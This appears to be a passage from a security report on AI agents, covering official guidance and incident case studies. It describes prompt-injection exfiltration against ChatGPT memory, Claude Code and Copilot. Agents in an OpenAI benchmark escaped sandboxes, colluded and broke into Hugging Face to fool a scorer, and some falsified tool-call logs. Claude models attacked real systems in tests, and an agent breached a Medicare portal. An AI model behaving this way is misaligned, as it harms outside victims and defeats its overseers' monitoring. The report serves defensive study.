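Confidential computing doesn't protect against a misled agent. Suppose an attacker uses a forged invoice to trick an agent into sending them money. The approved harness is running, the attestation is correct, and the payment request carries a valid credential, so only a rule about the payment itself could stop it. The attacker doesn't need to read the machine's memory, because the agent reads the attacker's text as part of its work.

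The protection also covers only data in the protected memory. OpenAI points out that a harness on a company's own server may send prompts, documents and tool results to a model provider. The provider's staff could still read this data unless the provider's machines have the same protection.

Wei and Xiong consider the user's own phone or laptop the strongest place to enforce an agent's limits, because it has security hardware and can work offline. They also call it the most exposed, since it holds the user's most sensitive data.

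### What official bodies ask for

In May 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) and its Five Eyes partners in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted register, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't on the register. The agencies also recommend complete mediation, which means checking permissions at every call and not just at start-up.

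They don't treat identity as sufficient. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because they correctly record that a trusted agent took each action. With a separate identity for the agent, investigators would know which agent to examine, but narrower permissions would have prevented most of the damage.

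Read literally, the guidance rules out both the invoice agent, which spends money, and the engineer's errand, which uses a confidential document. The NSA co-wrote the guidance, but the agency's own report on MCP, from the same month, includes advice for systems that handle health records and national security information. That report recommends running the MCP server locally when the data is private, and separating tools for public data from those for sensitive data. OpenAI, which sells agents, advises companies to start with a narrow purpose and expand access as they gain evidence that the limits work.

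The gap is smaller than it looks, because the Five Eyes agencies also recommend increasing access in stages. Their caution is easier to justify on present evidence for an agent that handles both secrets and text from strangers. But the OpenID Foundation's examples show that some companies have already gone further, and advice to avoid sensitive work doesn't help them do it safely.

The NSA also wants developers to sign individual MCP messages and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter a message or resend an old one. It warns that a server can change its behavior after a user approves it, often without triggering a new approval. OpenAI recommends reviewing any new capability before agents can use it.

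The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public for comments on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. These views are not CAISI requirements.

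The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an outside summary of the same filings, lists agent identity, narrow credentials, least privilege and a fixed policy layer among the most frequent requests. It also reports Anthropic and Microsoft's objection that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. In the invoice example, nobody breaks in or steals a credential, so a company might not recognise the renewal as something to report.

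*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October, partly addresses this. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This would exclude a typical prompt injection, where an attacker directs the agent. The practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test highly capable agents, rather than ordinary companies with an invoice agent.

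NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has also opened a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and NIST has begun a series of posts on the subject. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) discusses design in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Common standards are still some way off. The Five Eyes agencies call the relevant standards immature, and the proposed internet specification for agent authentication that OpenAI cites is an individual draft with no official status.

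### Evidence behind the advice

OpenAI, the NSA and the Five Eyes agencies give reasons and examples for their recommendations, but no measurements of how much harm the recommendations prevent. The surveys of MCP servers and cloud accounts record how common a weakness is, but not whether organisations that fixed it had fewer losses.

Experiments described earlier indirectly support some of the Five Eyes agencies' guidance. Progent's results support checking each call against fixed rules outside the model, and Cheng and Tsao's pair of agents supports separating the agent that reads from the one that acts. The evidence is weaker for two other recommendations. The agencies suggest filters that detect prompt injection, as one layer among several, but Nasr and colleagues defeated all 12 published defences they attacked. The agencies also rely on human approval for high-stakes actions, but Anthropic's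 testers approved about 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands.

There is no comparable evidence on task tokens or short-lived credentials for agents. The case for them comes from experience with other software, where they are a sensible precaution against theft. It's much less clear how long they should last. An hour may be reasonable for a program that does one fixed job, but an agent can make hundreds of calls in that time. Neither OpenAI nor the NSA recommends a specific lifetime.

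## Incident reports: which goal failed and what would have stopped it

Reports of real failures let us ask which safeguard was missing. In some cases, an outsider planted text that misled an agent, while in others an agent did harm while pursuing its operator's task, with no attacker involved. Labels that track untrusted text defend well against planted instructions, but they do much less to stop an agent that oversteps its task on its own.

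### Eleven attacks that began with planted text

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven published attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Code and the coding agents Cursor and Devin. For each attack, it lists the security principles the product violated. In the paper's table, all eleven attacks involve a failure of secure information flow, and six involve a failure of least privilege. Three involve incomplete mediation, two involve tampering with the trusted computing base, and two involve a failure to allow for human error. The smaller counts are debatable because the paper's text adds least privilege for the ChatGPT attack, which would bring that count to seven, and two more principles for the attack on Cursor.

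The score of eleven out of eleven is less striking given that the paper defines secure information flow to include both confidentiality and integrity. The definition covers secrets that leave a system and instructions that enter it from an unknown source. Every attack began with text that the agent shouldn't have obeyed, so all eleven qualify. Nine could expose the user's data, and the other two let the attacker run commands on the user's computer.

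The sample isn't random either. Security researcher Johann Rehberger published ten of the eleven attacks and co-wrote *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, an earlier analysis of the same cases. Both papers describe what an attacker could do to real products, but neither reports a number of victims.

Some of the flaws could have been prevented with little inconvenience to the user. Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings file, so a planted instruction could make it add a dangerous command to the list of commands it ran automatically. Blocking the agent from writing to that file stops the attack, and the user only has to change settings by hand. Most of the other attacks exploited abilities the user wanted the agent to have.

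### A poisoned memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can save facts about its user as "memories" and use them in later conversations. In 2024, Rehberger showed that an attacker could use a document or web page to plant instructions in the memories of ChatGPT's macOS app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained their text.

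Integrity failed first, because a stranger's words entered a store that the app treated as the user's own preferences. Confidentiality then failed in every later conversation, even if the user never opened the document again.

A trust label on each memory would have prevented the first failure if the label persisted between sessions, as FlowSh's file labels do. The permitted-flow policy from FIDES would have prevented the second, since the owner of an unknown server isn't a permitted reader of the conversation. The policy is more valuable than the label because it works however the instruction got into the memory.

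Labels would have made the app somewhat less convenient. For example, it would have had to ask the user before remembering a flight time from a booking email. The flow check would have blocked pictures from unapproved websites in any conversation with private content, which is a small loss in a chat app.

### A permitted command in Claude Code

In August 2025, Rehberger described an attack in which an instruction hidden in a code file told Claude Code to read secret keys on the developer's computer. The agent then put the keys in an internet address and ran a command to test the connection to it. To run the test, the computer had to look up the address, which sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but its developers had mistakenly exempted this one.

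Integrity failed first here too, when the agent followed instructions in the code file. But no developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions, so the exemption was the more avoidable mistake. It violated least privilege, since few coding tasks require network tests to any address the model chooses. Ajar's results showed the same weakness in lists of permitted tool names.

Removing the exemption would have closed this route, but the user would then have had to notice something odd about a network test that looked routine. Most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were much more obviously dangerous. It would be better to check the network traffic, whichever command produces it. FlowSh's proxy does this, although it would have to cover address lookups as well as ordinary requests. A rule against reading files that contain keys would add a second barrier.

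The developer would occasionally have to approve a new site, and would have to supply the keys some other way when the agent tests a program that needs them. This extra work is reasonable, because an attacker who steals the keys can use them to access whatever services they unlock.

### A summary request in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Another attack from 2024 began with a message that contained hidden instructions. When the recipient asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the message, Copilot searched for private information, such as other emails, and hid what it found as invisible characters in a harmless-looking link. When the recipient clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, although the third, a way to send data out, depended on the recipient's click.

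Integrity failed first, when Copilot responded to a request for a summary by searching the mailbox. It could do this because it had more access than it needed to summarise one message.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests stripping hidden characters from links and requiring approval whenever Copilot accesses sensitive data. It concedes that these measures give incomplete protection, partly because nobody can list every safe web address. The approvals would also be a heavy burden, because people use Copilot to read their mail and documents, and a large share of their requests would need approval.

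A quarantined model would be a better remedy for this request. It could summarise the message but couldn't search the mailbox, and the user would lose almost nothing. The user would lose more when asking for a summary of a message "and anything it refers to", because the message then has to influence which files Copilot opens.

Follow-up requests create a similar problem. *Systems Security Foundations* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, and then asks for a summary of the same issue. Each request needs a different minimum set of permissions. The agent could start again with an empty context, which is safe but erases what it has learned. If it keeps its context, the system has to choose new permissions while that context still contains text written by strangers.

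### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and without the safeguards of released products. The instructions allowed each agent to exploit only one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, and many agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat.

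OpenAI brought in two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research to study what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report says the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

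No outsider directed any of this. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The boundary that failed was a service that supplied the agents with software packages. The sandboxes blocked direct internet connections, but this service could contact outside sites on an agent's behalf. It also let agents leave information for one another, and agents in training runs had already done so in May, using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw. An agent that only needs to download packages doesn't need to leave information for others, so this access violated least privilege even before the break-in.

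OpenAI had several chances to act. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service broke down, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

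Closing known routes is one of the few remedies actually tried in any of these cases, and it failed because the agents could still use a large, general-purpose service with outside connections. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment and at first denied all outgoing traffic. That is much safer, but some of OpenAI's research needs packages or web pages, so the company has to decide what to allow again.

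On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with keys that agents from an earlier run had left in the service's storage. On 20 July, the resulting alert led OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in July, and its alignment assessment in September added a fourth. In all four, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

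| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
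| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in depth |

These models could reach the internet directly because nobody had closed the connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented all four incidents. The tests also lacked least privilege, since none of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack and no software limited it to the intended target.

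In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. It withdrew that judgement in September and now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The change of mind is based on experiments. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clear instructions about scope are therefore worth giving, but developers can't depend on them.

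An agent can't be isolated from the internet when its task requires access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Protection in such a test has to come from limits on which sites the agent may contact and what it may do there.

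### The Australian Medicare portal

Unlike the agents in these tests, which had instructions to attack something, the agent that entered an Australian government website in June 2026 was researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly got past repeated access blocks and reached non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Australian officials said it accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

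According to OpenAI, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, with no indication that it reached anyone's personal details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). The breach of confidentiality therefore seems to have been limited. The agent also breached integrity by writing to the server, whatever the files contained.

The portal's access controls failed, but OpenAI's limits on the agent were also too loose. An agent looking up statistics has no reason to keep trying after a site refuses it access, or to write to a government server. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments, where errors from ordinary tools often led models to choose more powerful ones.

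A harness could have restricted the agent to reading published pages and ended its visit to any site that refused it access. These limits would make the agent less useful for research. Many public databases require visitors to submit a search form, which can look like an attempt to change something. Some refusals are temporary faults, so the agent would also give up on some public pages.

The Australian government made the breach public in September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. In November, the government published the findings of a review and announced an AI safety regulator (*AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, The Queenslander, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information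 Age, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

### Trust labels and an overreaching agent

When a planted instruction manipulates an agent, a trust label can record that text from an untrusted source influenced the action. But an agent that overreaches is acting on its operator's request, which counts as trusted, so even an accurate label gives no reason to refuse the action.

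FIDES's permitted-flow policy restricts what an agent may do with confidential data it already holds, and the Medicare agent probably held none. The files it had no right to read were on somebody else's server. The trusted-action policy might have stopped the agent from writing to that server, because web pages had already made its context untrusted. But for the same reason, it would have blocked any other consequential action, including those the task needed. Under the looser "either" policy, the agent could have continued, since its requests contained nothing secret.

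Labels could have done more in the Hugging Face case, because most of the agents there got the idea for the attack from other agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and over 90 percent quickly joined in. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help with cheating and were inclined to help their peers. To a harness, a message from another agent is text from a source without authority, like a stranger's web page. A policy that refused consequential actions after an agent had read such messages might have kept the attack much smaller.

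However, labels don't protect anything if the agent can change them or bypass the software that checks them. About 7 percent of the agents in the investigators' records had falsified some of their tool calls, so that the log showed one command while another ran. The cases the investigators found were small tests, but a label based on such a log would have been wrong. The system that keeps the labels therefore has to be isolated from the agents first.

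Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever its reason for acting. Under a grant like those in AGAC, Anthropic's models could have attacked only the test machine, even if they were convinced that the whole internet was simulated. OpenAI's agents could have downloaded listed packages but not sent requests anywhere else.

Narrow permissions still depend on the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several independent controls, so that agents must defeat all of them at once. It still regards least privilege and separation between systems as vital.

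Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor also suggest making the exposed software smaller. A package service with accounts, plug-ins and outside connections is too complex to verify. A fixed, read-only copy of approved packages would give an agent much less to attack. Researchers would have to choose the packages in advance, and an agent that needed another would have to wait for someone to add it.

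### How often these failures happen

A case report can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, but not how often such failures happen, even when the company has searched many records.

Anthropic's July review found harmful behaviour in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later recreated the central problem of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because the review mostly covered runs in which the model may have had no reason to leave its test, while the simulation deliberately gave it one.

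The searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident, which the company found only while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found no other cases as serious as the four, but it depended on a model's judgement of what to report.

Victims may not notice an intrusion either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically. Until they do, the published cases depend heavily on where companies and researchers looked and what they chose to disclose.

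The reports are better evidence of what agents did than of why. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and may have given them too charitable a picture.

Claims about what would have prevented an incident are also usually untested. Nobody has published a rerun of the Copilot attack with a quarantined model, or of the Medicare task with read-only access. But the companies have tried some of their own safeguards on the recorded incidents. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions at Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure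 in ExploitGym tests.

Anthropic found that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. This result is good evidence for auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions.
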